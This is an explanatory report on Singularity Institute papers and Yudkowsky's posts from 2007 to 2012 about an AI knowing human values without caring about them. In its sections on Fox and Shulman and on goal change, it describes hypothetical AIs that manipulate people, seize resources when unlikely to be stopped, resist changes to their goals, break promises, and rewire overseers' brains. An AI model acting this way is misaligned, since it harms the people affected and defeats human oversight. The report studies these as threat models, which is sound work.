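# Knowing versus caring about human values in Singularity Institute papers, 2010 to 2012

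## What is the gap between knowing and caring, and what had the blog posts said about it by 2009?

In the study of artificial intelligence, the knowing-versus-caring gap is the difference between an AI having accurate beliefs about human values or intentions and being motivated to act on them. A swindler shows the same gap. A man who courts a widow to get at her savings might work out that she wants company, worries about her grandchildren's school fees, and would hate to look foolish in front of her sister. He understands these concerns, perhaps better than her family does, but he uses them to choose what to tell her next, so learning more about her wishes would make him a better swindler.

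Between 2010 and 2012 the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published conference papers and book chapters on this gap. They argued that a highly capable AI could know what people value and not care about it, like this man with the widow, though the AI would bear no malice and no one would have meant it to turn out that way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Institute, had already worked out most of the argument in blog posts between 2007 and 2009, often making several different claims at once.

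### Goals, utility functions and three claims

In this literature, an agent "cares" about something if that thing is among its goals, whether or not the agent has feelings. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. Money is an instrumental goal for most people. An observer cannot always tell from behaviour which kind of goal an agent is pursuing. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) uses the human taste for novelty as an example. This taste might have evolved because it made people explore, but people now want novelty for its own sake, as a final goal. A machine might explore just as much but stop once exploring no longer helped it achieve its other goals.

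The gap is easiest to see in an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as it can. Since the agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, it weighs each outcome by its probability. The score of an action *a* is then

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

summed over the possible outcomes *o*, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Everything it believes, including everything it believes about people, sits in P. What it pursues sits in U. The stock example is a paperclip maximizer, an AI whose U simply counts paperclips. If this machine discovers that its owner is sick of paperclips, the discovery changes P: the owner is now more likely to reach for the off switch, and the machine should plan for that. U still counts paperclips.

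Separating knowing from caring this cleanly is partly an assumption about how engineers will build advanced AI. Muehlhauser and Helm made the assumption openly in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). They had in mind a future design with a utility function that "encodes value for states of affairs". They set aside the reinforcement learning agents of their day, which aim only to maximize expected reward and might hijack their own reward signal.

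This report distinguishes three claims. The possibility claim is that an AI could know what humans value without being motivated by it. The default claim is that an AI will not be motivated by human values unless its designers succeed in giving it that motivation. The specification claim is that human values are too complex for designers to specify as an AI's goal, either by writing them down or by giving examples.

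None of these claims follows from the others, as some invented worlds show. In the first, people value only keeping warm, and AIs trained on human conversation nearly always end up wanting people to be warm. An engineer could still build a machine that knew all about warmth but counted paperclips instead, so the possibility claim is true. The default claim is false, because AIs usually end up caring whether or not anyone works at it. The specification claim is also false, because the goal takes one line to write.

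Now suppose that understanding brings motivation with it. Some moral philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act good without wanting at least a little to do it. Suppose this is true of machines too, so the possibility claim is false, and that people still value only warmth. An AI that schedules freight and never meets any evidence about people will be unmoved by their wish to be warm until a designer tells it about the wish. The default claim therefore holds, because the AI doesn't know what people value.

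Human values could be as complex as they seem to be even if understanding them were enough to make an AI care about them. In that case, programmers could not list the values or convey them through labelled examples, but an AI that spent some years among people would work them out unaided and come to care about them. Its designers would have failed at the task that is too hard according to the specification claim, but their failure would have done no harm.

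A worry about real machines depends on each claim. If the possibility claim were false, intelligence alone would make an AI care about human values. If the default claim were false, an indifferent AI would exist only if somebody deliberately built one. And if human values were easy to specify, designers could write them into the AI.

### The Institute and its turn to academic venues

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. Its central idea was Friendly AI, meaning AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable as it improves itself. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a very long technical report, described the design features such a system would need and analysed how AI psychology was likely to differ from human psychology. After that, he argued in public largely on mailing lists and then on the blogs *Overcoming Bias* and *Less Wrong*, whose readers were devoted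 but included few academics.

Around 2010 people at the Institute set out to change this. Carl Shulman, then a volunteer, posted a *Singularity Call For Papers* (2010) for a track at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy, held in Munich that October. Shulman wrote that good papers could "legitimate and cultivate the field" and so reduce the risk of human extinction, though poor ones might do the opposite. He had heard that the Institute might pay for some authors' travel. The following March, Luke Muehlhauser gave more practical reasons in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* (2011): many donors could tell a conference paper from a journal article, the Institute's views would look "less cult-like", and its staff would spend less time explaining why you can't just program an AI to maximize human happiness. By the end of that summer, according to Muehlhauser's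 *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, the Institute had hired him and Shulman as researchers and Louie Helm as director of development. These three wrote or co-wrote several of the papers.

The Singularity Institute did not expect its papers to contain new theory. In an exchange headed *academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser explained that most of them borrowed heavily from mailing-list discussions and *Less Wrong* posts, and that nobody was waiting for a paper before advancing the subject. Papers were for background material that insiders already accepted but had not yet written up. Readers therefore need to know the posts to understand what the papers claimed.

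### Writing values down

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also set a separate chance of a reset for each outcome. If that chance is 99% when a coin lands heads and 1% when it lands tails, even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The pump has no mind and takes no instructions in English.

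The user, who is in a wheelchair, has an elderly mother inside a burning building. He holds up her photograph to identify her to the pump, and makes a reset less likely the farther she is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, moving it rapidly away from the centre. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and pressing it automatically counts as a terrible outcome in every wish. But a burning beam kills the user before he can reach the button, so it is never pressed and this outcome also scores well.

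The user might patch the wish by ruling out explosions, in which case his mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each patch rules out only one bad route, and the user wanted far more than distance. He also wanted her life, her health, her peace of mind, the family dog's life if it could be saved easily, and the right outcome in many cases he has never considered. Yudkowsky granted that a finite description would cover all these judgments, since a brain is finite, but that description need not be short. He concluded that no wish is safe if it is "smaller than an entire human morality". The only safe genie is one that already shares the wisher's standards, and the wisher would hardly need to tell it anything.

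This is the version of the specification claim that concerns writing a goal down. The story cannot support the possibility claim, because the pump knows nothing and so cannot be an example of knowing without caring. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky insisted that the post is about what one must get a superintelligence to value and was never about what one could understand. The story supports him to the extent that it sets no limit on what a machine could understand, but it also contains no machine that understands.

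A few weeks later, in *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), Yudkowsky turned to people who proposed a single simple goal for a superintelligence, such as "complexity". One defence of this goal is that the machine would recognise the complexity of the bond between mother and child and therefore protect it. But a machine that sought complexity would also check whether anything else was more complex. The defender had started from the value of parental love and reasoned backwards to a principle that seemed to deliver it. Yudkowsky wrote that humans have "a thousand shards of desire", none of them derived from the others, and that a superintelligence with all but one could still produce something worse than death. His example was an AI that gives people everything they want except control over their own lives.

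Yudkowsky pressed this last point hardest in *Value is Fragile* (2009). A mind with almost all of human value, lacking only boredom, might replay one excellent experience forever. A mind lacking only the requirement that feelings correspond to something real would enjoy the sense of discovery without discovering anything. "A single blow and all value shatters", he wrote, though he added that only some blows would do this.

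The claim that human values are fragile is stronger than the claim that they are complex. A photograph is complex, but it can lose a few pixels without anyone minding. Yudkowsky's argument for fragility assumes an agent that pushes its goal to the limit and controls the whole future, because only such an agent would produce endless repetition if its goal lacked one term. An AI that had less power, or that people could still correct, might make the same mistake and do much less damage. The boredom example illustrates fragility but does not show how many parts of human value are fragile in this way. Yudkowsky did not claim that it did, and said that the full defence lay in three quarters of everything he had written for *Overcoming Bias*.

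*Value is Fragile* also touches on the other two claims. Yudkowsky wrote that human values "do not emerge in all possible minds", which is close to the possibility claim. He also wrote that they will not appear from nowhere to overrule a paperclip maximizer's utility function. This is the default claim, that a mind will lack human values unless somebody puts them there, and he had argued for it the previous summer.

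### No reader inside the machine

Yudkowsky's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008) responds to one of the most common reactions to Friendly AI, that a machine able to rewrite its own code would just remove any constraints its makers had placed on it. Yudkowsky asked where the decision to remove them would come from. "The program is the AI", and all its decisions result from that code and the data the code lets in. People mistakenly imagine a small ghost inside the computer that reads the program as a letter of instruction and decides whether to follow it.

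The imagined ghost can be helpful as well as rebellious. The post retells a tutor's story about a student whose program printed the total price of some apples and carrots before the lines that calculated it, and so always printed zero. The student thought the computer should see what he obviously meant and put the lines in order. A commenter objected that the student had a point, since some programming languages do let the programmer write such lines in any order, but those languages do so because somebody designed them to, which was Yudkowsky's point. He made the same point with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which found better moves than its programmers could have, though every move resulted from a chain of causes that began with their code.

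Applied to values, this gives the default claim that an AI will not notice that its goal is a poor version of what its makers had in mind and correct it, unless they have built in something to do so. The post's wording, though, is about perception as much as motive. Yudkowsky wrote that "the ghost will not see" things that seem obvious to the programmer unless the programmer knows how to make it see them. He did not discuss an AI that sees what its makers meant and carries on regardless. That case still follows from his argument, because seeing what the makers meant and acting on it are two separate things to build.

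A companion post of the same month, *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), comes nearer to the possibility claim. Whether an argument compels anyone, Yudkowsky held, depends on the mind that processes it, and a mind is a lawful physical system with no inner judge who must bow to good reasons. It would follow that a mind could take in every argument for human welfare and stay exactly as it was. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general version of this idea in 2012 under the name of the orthogonality thesis.)

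The ghost argument shows that an AI's concern for people must have a cause somewhere in its design or its data, but not that the cause is rare. If ordinary training on human material were enough to produce that concern, the argument in *Ghosts in the Machine* would still hold, but there would be little to fear. Yudkowsky believed that ordinary methods would fail to produce it. "The default case of FOOM is an unFriendly AI", he wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), using "FOOM" to mean a machine's rapid improvement of itself. He expected researchers "with shallow insights" to build an AI that altered itself haphazardly, with its values drifting as it did so, until it was capable enough to lock in whatever values it had by then. As its title indicates, the post gives his opinion without the supporting argument.

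### Teaching values by example

In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky argued against the hope that designers could teach machines the human values they cannot write down. He was replying to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had proposed training machines on human expressions of happiness. Yudkowsky began with a story that he admitted might not be true. Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then sorts 100 new photographs correctly, but at the Pentagon it does no better than chance. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

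A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures. A concept here is any way of sorting the pictures into "yes" and "no", so the number of concepts is 2 raised to the number of pictures. However many labelled examples the teacher supplies, an enormous number of concepts will fit them all but disagree with one another about the next picture. The concept the machine learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some generalisations over others.

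Moral concepts add a further problem. A machine could not learn from photographs of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether it is murder to switch off the life support of a patient whose brain is largely gone. No ancient Greek was ever on life support, so the considerations that matter in such a case did not affect how anyone labelled the photographs. From problems like these, Yudkowsky concluded that the real problem of Friendly AI is "one of communication", of conveying the boundaries of a category like "good" while the AI is still in its "childhood", and that the novice is wrong to see it as forcing a machine to obey.

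A commenter objected that the argument would imply that neural networks, and induction in general, can never work, when in fact they often do. This is a fair reply to the arithmetic, because we can't tell which concept a given learner will pick by counting the concepts that fit the data, and learners with a suitable bias do identify tanks. The life-support example is harder to dismiss, because the teacher hasn't yet worked out the right answer either.

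The post *Magical Categories* itself argues for the specification claim, and read without its comments it suggests that the danger is an AI that never grasps what "good" means. In the comments, Yudkowsky described a different danger while arguing with Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind. Legg thought the ability to form deep abstractions was close to the essence of intelligence. He therefore expected a superintelligence to tell smiling faces from happy people easily, and to form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness once it had learned enough about the world. He suspected that making those models its goals would then not be all that hard, since its builders could open up its "brain" and find them.

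Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence would not confuse smiles with happiness, but concluded that one whose makers had rewarded it for producing smiles "will go on focusing on smiling faces, not happiness". He expected an unfriendly AI's models of human moral reasoning to be "highly empirically accurate and well-calibrated", but thought it would form them to predict people's reactions and use the predictions to manipulate people. Such an AI is in the same position as the swindler, and this is the plainest statement of the possibility claim in these posts.

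The post and the comments are consistent if they are read as describing different stages of an AI's development. The difficulty of communication arises early, while designers are still setting the goal of an AI that understands little. The AI develops accurate models later, when its goal is already in place and better understanding does not correct it. But Yudkowsky did not make this connection in the post itself, which barely mentions the AI's later understanding of morality.

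The AI described in the comments is also not a complete expert on human values. It sorts events by whether they make people approve, so it groups bribes and lies with good deeds. It studies people only to steer them, so it has no reason to work out what they would want if they knew all the facts. They don't know all the facts, so the answer has no effect on their behaviour. On this view, an AI's indifference to human values leaves its knowledge of them incomplete. Legg doubted that it would miss very much. He answered that human beings are "swimming in this sea of morals every day", in soap operas, in politics, and in a friend's telephone call about a broken relationship, and that nobody could predict people without understanding those morals.

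Legg and Yudkowsky agreed on the possibility claim. Legg added, for other readers, that good models of human ethics would not mean that "the machine will take this as its goal". Yudkowsky allowed that an AI could learn most of what it needed to know about morality by watching people. He also allowed that the remaining step, from what people approve to what they would approve on reflection, might be short enough for programmers to manage. An AI with other goals would still have no reason to take that step.

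## Why did Fox and Shulman argue in 2010 that superintelligence does not imply benevolence?

Carl Shulman, who had posted the call for papers for the October 2010 Munich conference, co-wrote a six-page paper for its proceedings with Joshua Fox. Fox was starting to lecture on AI at Israeli universities, according to his web page *AI Risk*. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) argued that a machine much cleverer and better informed than people might still not treat them well.

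Some writers on AI thought that superintelligence would imply benevolence. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of the book *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall argued that people had become morally better by becoming smarter, and that machines would continue this improvement until they were wiser and more honest than their makers. Yet people do not usually treat cleverness as a sign of good character. Psychologists who study first impressions separate competence from morality, as *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* explains. They also separate trust in someone's ability from trust in their integrity, since a client might trust an accountant's arithmetic but not her honesty.

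Yudkowsky's blog posts had mostly attacked hopes like Hall's by explaining that a machine has no ghost inside to improve on its code. Fox and Shulman started instead from moral motivation, and asked what could lead any kind of agent to treat others well. Philosophers have discussed this question since Plato told of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, then uses it to seduce the queen and kill the king. They could judge Fox and Shulman's answer without first accepting anything about genies or self-improving code.

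An AI-generated abstract of the paper in Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists three ways intelligence might lead to good conduct. An agent might find that kindness serves its other goals, have a lasting disposition to be kind, or value human welfare for its own sake. Fox later set out much of the reasoning in *Benevolence* (2012), an article for the *Less Wrong* wiki that cites the paper. He wrote that an AI must seek human welfare as a final goal, "for the humans' benefit, not for itself". An AI that is kind only to serve some other goal would stop being kind once kindness was no longer useful.

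### Kindness that pays

People often cooperate because they expect something in return. Fox mentioned immediate favours, the value of a good reputation, and societies that reward cooperation and punish misbehaviour. A plumber who overcharges one customer may lose the business of everyone on the street. A cleverer plumber should see this sooner, so intelligence seems to encourage honesty even in someone who cares only about money.

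Fox objected that this works for an AI only while people are roughly its equals in power. An AI much more intelligent than people will not care about the rewards and punishments they can deliver.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the motive disappears. Suppose that an AI wants only paperclips and runs a factory under contract with a town. If it keeps to the contract, it will make 60 million paperclips. If it seizes the town's steel and gets away with it, it will make 100 million. If it tries and fails, the town will close the factory and it will make none. Let *p* be the chance that the town stops it. In millions of paperclips,

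EU(cooperate) = 60

EU(seize) = (1 − *p*) × 100 + *p* × 0 = 100 − 100*p*.

With a 70% chance of being stopped, the AI expects 30 million paperclips from seizing the steel, so it keeps to the contract. With a 5% chance it expects 95 million, so it takes the steel. It may know exactly as much about the townspeople in both cases, and it cares about them equally little. The break-even point is *p* = 0.4. If *C* is the payoff from cooperating, *S* from successful seizure and *F* from failure, the AI cooperates when

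*p* > (*S* − *C*) / (*S* − *F*).

Shulman (2010) examined this kind of comparison in a companion paper, *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that advanced AIs with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. Shulman held that whether such an AI attacks people depends on how much utility it expects from cooperating, from successful aggression and from failure. If reliably safe AI proved infeasible, he suggested, people might still reduce the risk by building AIs whose demands for resources they could easily satisfy. They might also make a credible commitment to narrow the difference between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by force.

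Both suggestions lower the break-even point. If the town guarantees enough extra steel to raise the contract's yield to 90 million paperclips, cooperation is the AI's better choice whenever its chance of being stopped is above 10%. If the AI has no use for more than 60 million paperclips, it gains nothing from seizure. Rough equality of power is therefore not strictly necessary, though Fox's wording would suggest it is, because a weak party can keep the peace with a strong one that wants little. But if the AI wants a great deal, and seizing everything within reach would yield a trillion paperclips against 60 million under the contract, cooperation is the better choice only if the chance of being stopped is above 99.99%.

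People can also lose their value as partners. Fox used the human treatment of horses as an example in a talk on the paper's thesis, according to the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon's blog post *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010). Americans kept more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and lorries had taken over their work. The horses had never been able to punish their owners, but most were no longer worth feeding once machines could replace them. In the same way, an AI that can do without human labour gains less from cooperating with people, even if their power to resist it has not changed.

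### A kind character

A lasting disposition might survive these changes. A village club treasurer of settled character, alone with the cash box, leaves the money where it is without working out the chance of getting caught. Such a character can also benefit the person who has it, because people prefer to deal with someone who would be honest even when nobody was looking. Fox noted that people want to signal that they are truly altruistic, as far as they can show their real motives, and that this brings them cooperation later.

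The benefit of good character depends partly on human limitations. Most people find it hard to fake warmth for decades, and they can't switch off their character when cheating becomes worthwhile. The easiest way to seem trustworthy for a lifetime is often to be trustworthy. An intelligent agent might therefore acquire a good character for selfish reasons and keep it after those reasons no longer applied.

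Fox and Shulman thought a highly intelligent AI was unlikely to become benevolent by such routes without deliberate design and the right preconditions. The comparison with people suggests why. A machine far stronger than us might show every outward sign of good character without having it. If it had adopted a cooperative disposition for gain, it might be able to remove that disposition once it no longer needed partners. Its good behaviour while it was weak would then be poor evidence of how it would behave later.

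*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), applies the point to bargaining. In its example, people could still shut down a young AI, but they let it grow into a superintelligence in return for its agreement to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future that humans would consider wonderful. The page predicts that the AI would break the agreement, partly because it probably would not value keeping promises for its own sake. A human debtor with a sense of honour might repay a creditor who had lost all power to collect, but making the bargain would not give the AI a sense of honour.

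### Kindness for its own sake

An AI that valued human welfare as a final goal would need no threats or contracts. Some hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would recognise moral truths and act on them. The philosopher Leonard Dung more recently rejected this hope in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, arguing that a superintelligence with bad final goals would usually keep them, however good its moral judgement.

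Fox considered a more gradual change, which he called a "Kantian shift" after Immanuel Kant. For example, a man might start visiting an elderly neighbour because he hopes to inherit her flat, but two years later he would keep visiting even if she had left it to someone else. An earlier version of Fox's article describes benevolence in such a shift as changing "from a merely instrumental value to a terminal one", meaning that it comes to be valued for its own sake. Since people sometimes change like this, an AI that began by helping them for gain might also come to care about them for their own sake.

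Fox thought this unlikely in a sufficiently powerful AI, because changing its goals would generally make it less likely to achieve them. Suppose that the factory AI's utility function *U* counts only paperclips, and that it could replace this with *U*′, which counts paperclips but also gives some weight to human welfare. Let *a* be the action that scores highest by *U*, and *a*′ the action it would take after the change. The AI has not changed yet, so it judges both actions by *U*:

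EU<sub>*U*</sub>(*a*′) ≤ EU<sub>*U*</sub>(*a*).

This must hold, because *a* is by definition the best available action according to *U*. When helping people is also the best way to make paperclips, *a* and *a*′ are the same. When they differ, the altered AI might leave steel in a bridge because people use it to get to work, and so make fewer paperclips. The change therefore sometimes reduces the number of paperclips and never increases it, so the unaltered AI should refuse the change and guard against it happening by accident.

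The inequality assumes that the AI's goals affect the world only through its actions, which is false if people can read those goals and respond to them. Suppose the townspeople can inspect the AI's utility function and will shut it down unless it truly cares about them. The AI expects no paperclips if it keeps its current goals and perhaps 50 million if it changes them, so it has a reason to change even if it values only paperclips. Such a bargain could produce real and lasting benevolence. But people would have to read the AI's goals correctly, be able to shut it down, and prevent it from secretly arranging to change back. They would have to secure all this while the AI was still weak, so the benevolence would depend a good deal on their planning.

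The argument also applies only to changes that the agent chooses or can prevent. The man visiting his neighbour might well have refused a pill at the start that would make him go on visiting for nothing, but he became fond of her without ever deciding to. An AI's goals might change in a similar way through further training, at least until it understood itself well enough to notice and resist. Fox could accept this, because he limited his claim to powerful AIs. But an AI might acquire a final concern for people before it became powerful, and the same reasoning would then lead it to protect that concern. Unnoticed changes could just as easily remove such a concern, so neither outcome is guaranteed.

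The argument applies to real machines to the extent that they resemble an agent that chooses by a utility function. Fox's article cites Omohundro alongside the 2010 paper for the claim that AIs resist changes to their goals. *AI prediction case study 5* assesses Omohundro's argument and divides it into a weaker claim, that a generic AI design could end up with such drives, and a stronger one, that it very likely would. It found strong evidence for the weaker claim. That evidence shows that people can't count on a Kantian shift, but not that such a shift would be rare.

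### Which claim the paper supports

Fox and Shulman needed only one coherent example of a superintelligence that was not benevolent to show that superintelligence does not imply benevolence. The factory AI is such an example, because it might understand the townspeople perfectly and use that knowledge to estimate whether they could stop it. The paper therefore gives good support to the claim that a superintelligence could lack benevolence. Its argument still allows that intelligence can improve behaviour, since a clever AI might behave very well while its neighbours had power over it.

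In their conclusion, Fox and Shulman went further and made the default claim. They held that the three routes are insufficient, or unlikely to work in highly intelligent AIs unless somebody deliberately designs for them. Even if they were right about every route, that would show only that intelligence is unlikely to make an AI benevolent if it wasn't already. The AI might have had some concern for people from the start, as an accident of its training. To establish the default claim, they would also have to show that such accidents are rare.

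In his talk, as Cannon reports it, Fox argued that most complex goals would probably be incompatible with human welfare, because the atoms of the universe can be organised in an enormous number of ways and humanity can survive in only a very narrow set of them. This argument has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's count of the concepts that fit a set of photographs. Nobody chooses an AI's goals by picking an arrangement of atoms at random, so the proportion of arrangements that would kill us is not the probability that engineers will build an AI that aims for one of them. The argument does show that, for humanity to survive, a powerful AI would need a goal that favours human survival fairly specifically, or some reason not to pursue its other goals to the limit.

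The argument depends little on the claim that human values are hard to specify. In his wiki article, Fox calls for an AI that promotes the full set of human values, which may well be hard to write down. But an AI could know a perfect one-line definition of human welfare and still have the same reasons to take the steel.

Two years after the conference, Muehlhauser and Helm cited the paper, along with work by Nick Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, to support a warning that a vastly powerful AI could be disastrous if its goals differed from ours. Fox and Shulman contributed the argument that greater intelligence would not by itself make an AI's goals match ours.

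### Cannon's objection

Cannon agreed with Fox that engineers should work carefully to build benevolence into a superintelligence rather than assume it would appear on its own. But he doubted Fox's arguments against benevolence emerging spontaneously, and questioned whether a superintelligence without benevolence could last.

Cannon answered the example of the horses by pointing to the growing influence of the animal rights movement, though that influence came too late for most working horses. This is a good reply to the view that the strong never come to care about the weak. It doesn't show that the strong benefit from being kind, because animals are no better able to reward or punish people than they were before. If anything, the movement shows that its members value animal welfare for its own sake. But humans could feel sympathy long before they had read any arguments about animals, and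 Cannon would need some reason to expect a machine to start out with a similar capacity.

Cannon also argued that a simple goal might defeat itself. A superintelligence that wanted to win at chess, make money or cure cancer could hardly succeed if it destroyed the circumstances that make those things possible, and he asked whether such an intelligence would really be a superintelligence. This is a fair point for some goals, since money is worthless without anyone to accept it. But it gives the AI a reason to preserve only what its goal requires. Paperclips can exist without people. Chess requires an opponent, but a copy of the AI would do. If its programmers had defined curing cancer as reducing the number of cancer cells to zero, the AI could meet that definition by killing every patient.

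Cannon found Fox's account of goal change weak. According to his report of the talk, Fox's only reason for thinking that a superintelligence would not move towards benevolence was that it would lack the competing goals that change many people over time. Cannon replied that natural minds and even existing programs have competing goals whose influence depends on the context, and he doubted that an inflexible intelligence could count as a superintelligence. Intelligence plainly requires flexibility about means, but Cannon gave no argument that it also requires flexibility about final goals. A chess program that switches from attack to defence, for example, changes its means but still has the goal of winning. Cannon had a stronger case for doubting that an AI must have one tidy set of goals. An AI with several conflicting goals might change in ways that the paperclip example does not predict,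 though some of those changes could be harmful.

Cannon's last argument was about evolution. He doubted that a superintelligence could persist if it did not respond to the pressures that had pushed humans towards greater benevolence. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, a reply to a later optimist about the same trend, begins by identifying one claim on which the optimism rests, that cooperators with an ethical system at least as advanced as ours will dominate the world. Even if they do, a group of superintelligences could be scrupulously fair among themselves and have no more reason to cooperate with people than the factory AI has once the town can't stop it. Humans came under pressure to cooperate largely because they needed one another and could hurt one another, and superintelligences might need and fear only one another. A single superintelligence with no rivals would not face even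 that pressure. Selection also takes time, so even if a hostile superintelligence could not persist, as Cannon hoped, it might kill everyone before it failed.

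## What did the 2011 paper on complex values say about an AI that does what its code says?

Fox and Shulman wrote for philosophers. In August 2011, Yudkowsky took the argument to people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), at an AGI conference held at Google's headquarters in California. In a six-page paper in the proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, eds., 2011), he argued that a published plan for making machines love people would end with a galaxy full of microscopic smiley faces.

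### Two titles and two abstracts

The paper exists in two versions. The AGI Conference listed it as *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, and the Institute put a long version online under that title. The proceedings contain a much shorter version, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011).

The abstracts differ in the same way. In the long version's abstract, Yudkowsky argued that the short phrase "positive outcome" hides a great deal of complexity. He said people miss it because they consider only the attractive possible actions and because they imagine a ghost in the machine that interprets the code. He predicted that a future that inherited nothing from human values would be worthless, even to researchers who consider their values cosmopolitan, meaning not tied to human bodies or desires.

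In the proceedings abstract, Yudkowsky gave a few reasons to think that Friendly AI can be achieved, though "not simply or trivially so". He called detailed learning from human values "a wise strategy", whereas it is required according to the long title, and he left out the worthless futures.

The conference accepted 28 of its 103 submissions as full papers and 26, including Yudkowsky's, as short ones. Lack of space can explain the missing arguments but not the milder wording, since "required" is shorter than "a wise strategy". Whatever his reason, the milder wording suits the six-page paper better, because in it he gives reasons to distrust simple plans and doesn't try to rule out every alternative.

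The same volume includes papers by some of the people Yudkowsky disagreed with. One is Mark Waser's ten-page *Rational Universal Benevolence*, subtitled "Simpler, Safer, and Wiser Than 'Friendly AI'". Two others are by Bill Hibbard, whose plan to build loving machines Yudkowsky was attacking.

### The missing reader

The paper begins with a story that Yudkowsky had already used in *Ghosts in the Machine*, about a student whose program printed the price of some apples and carrots before calculating it. This time he includes the code, which has a second mistake. The last line adds the number of carrots to their price instead of multiplying. If a customer buys 3 apples at 2 pence each and 4 carrots at 5 pence each, the bill should be 26 pence, but the program prints 0. If the computer put the lines in the right order, as the student thought it should, it would print 15.

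Yudkowsky didn't mention this mistake, but it supports his argument. A computer can sort lines into a workable order without information about their purpose. To change the plus sign, it would need both the information that the student wanted a grocery bill and an instruction to act on it.

Yudkowsky concluded that "The AI simply is the code". He had used almost the same words two years before the blog post, in a mailing-list argument with Hibbard. In that message, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he wrote that nobody gives the AI its code to look over and hand back if the code does the wrong thing.

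The paper added a prominent opponent and some academic references to the blog's argument. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had written in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that no purely technical strategy could make AI safe, because a greater intelligence will always get around the measures of a lesser one. Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment in which Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi will refuse it, because he doesn't want to kill people now. Yudkowsky argued that rational agents will ordinarily keep their utility functions when they change themselves. He cited Omohundro, as well as Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a self-improving program called the Gödel machine.

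Fox used similar reasoning to argue that a powerful AI would not drift towards benevolence, but Yudkowsky saw it as a reason for hope. The makers of Deep Blue could not predict its moves, but they could tell from its code that it would try to win. Yudkowsky argued that if programmers could build an AI that had a known utility function and was competent at modifying itself, they could expect it to keep that function as it grew more intelligent. In his view, Kurzweil had overlooked the possibility of a greater intelligence that did not want to get around its own goals.

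The default claim follows as it did in the blog post, because an AI with no ghost inside it to remove a good goal also has none to repair a bad one.

Yudkowsky then considered the obvious remedy of writing code that makes the AI check whether it is doing what its programmers meant. Programmers have long jokingly called such an instruction DWIM, or "Do What I Mean". Yudkowsky thought something like it was an extremely good idea. But if the programmers wrote it as "maximize the satisfaction of the programmers with the code", the AI might satisfy them more completely by rewiring their brains than by making any change to its program.

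With this example, the argument can't depend only on the absence of a ghost. That absence shows that somebody must write the instruction to do what the makers meant, but not that the instruction is hard to write. To show that it is hard, Yudkowsky needed the specification claim, which most of the rest of the paper is about.

### The options people don't think of

The long version also explains why clever people propose goals with such unpleasant results. The explanation probably comes from Yudkowsky's (2008) blog post *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, which discusses a mistake in biology. Some biologists before 1966 believed that predators would limit their own breeding to avoid running out of prey. When Michael Wade later bred flour beetles in the laboratory and selected for groups with small populations, the adults ate eggs and larvae, including one another's, instead of evolving restraint.

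Someone who has to keep a village's population down might think of smaller families, but is unlikely to consider eating the neighbours' children. Yudkowsky's explanation was that a human brain searches for options that already rank high by human preferences and never generates most of the others. This saves people a lot of time when they plan for themselves, but misleads them when they predict what a process with different preferences, or none, will produce. A person who hears "make people happy" thinks of better hospitals and shorter working hours, and may not think of putting electrodes in their brains.

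This explains how a bad proposal can look good. It isn't evidence against any particular proposal, but it weakens the common defence that nobody can think of a way for the plan to go wrong. The proceedings version omits this explanation and goes straight from the absence of a ghost in the machine to its discussion of Hibbard.

### Hibbard's plan and the smiley faces

Hibbard published his plan in 2001, in a column in *Computer Graphics*. He wanted to give intelligent machines an innate emotion, "unconditional love for all humans", rather than restrain them with laws. Designers would first build "relatively simple machines" that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their values, so that human happiness rewarded the machines and unhappiness punished them. The machines would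 also learn to predict people's future happiness, much as investors' programs predict prices, and would value the happiness they predicted.

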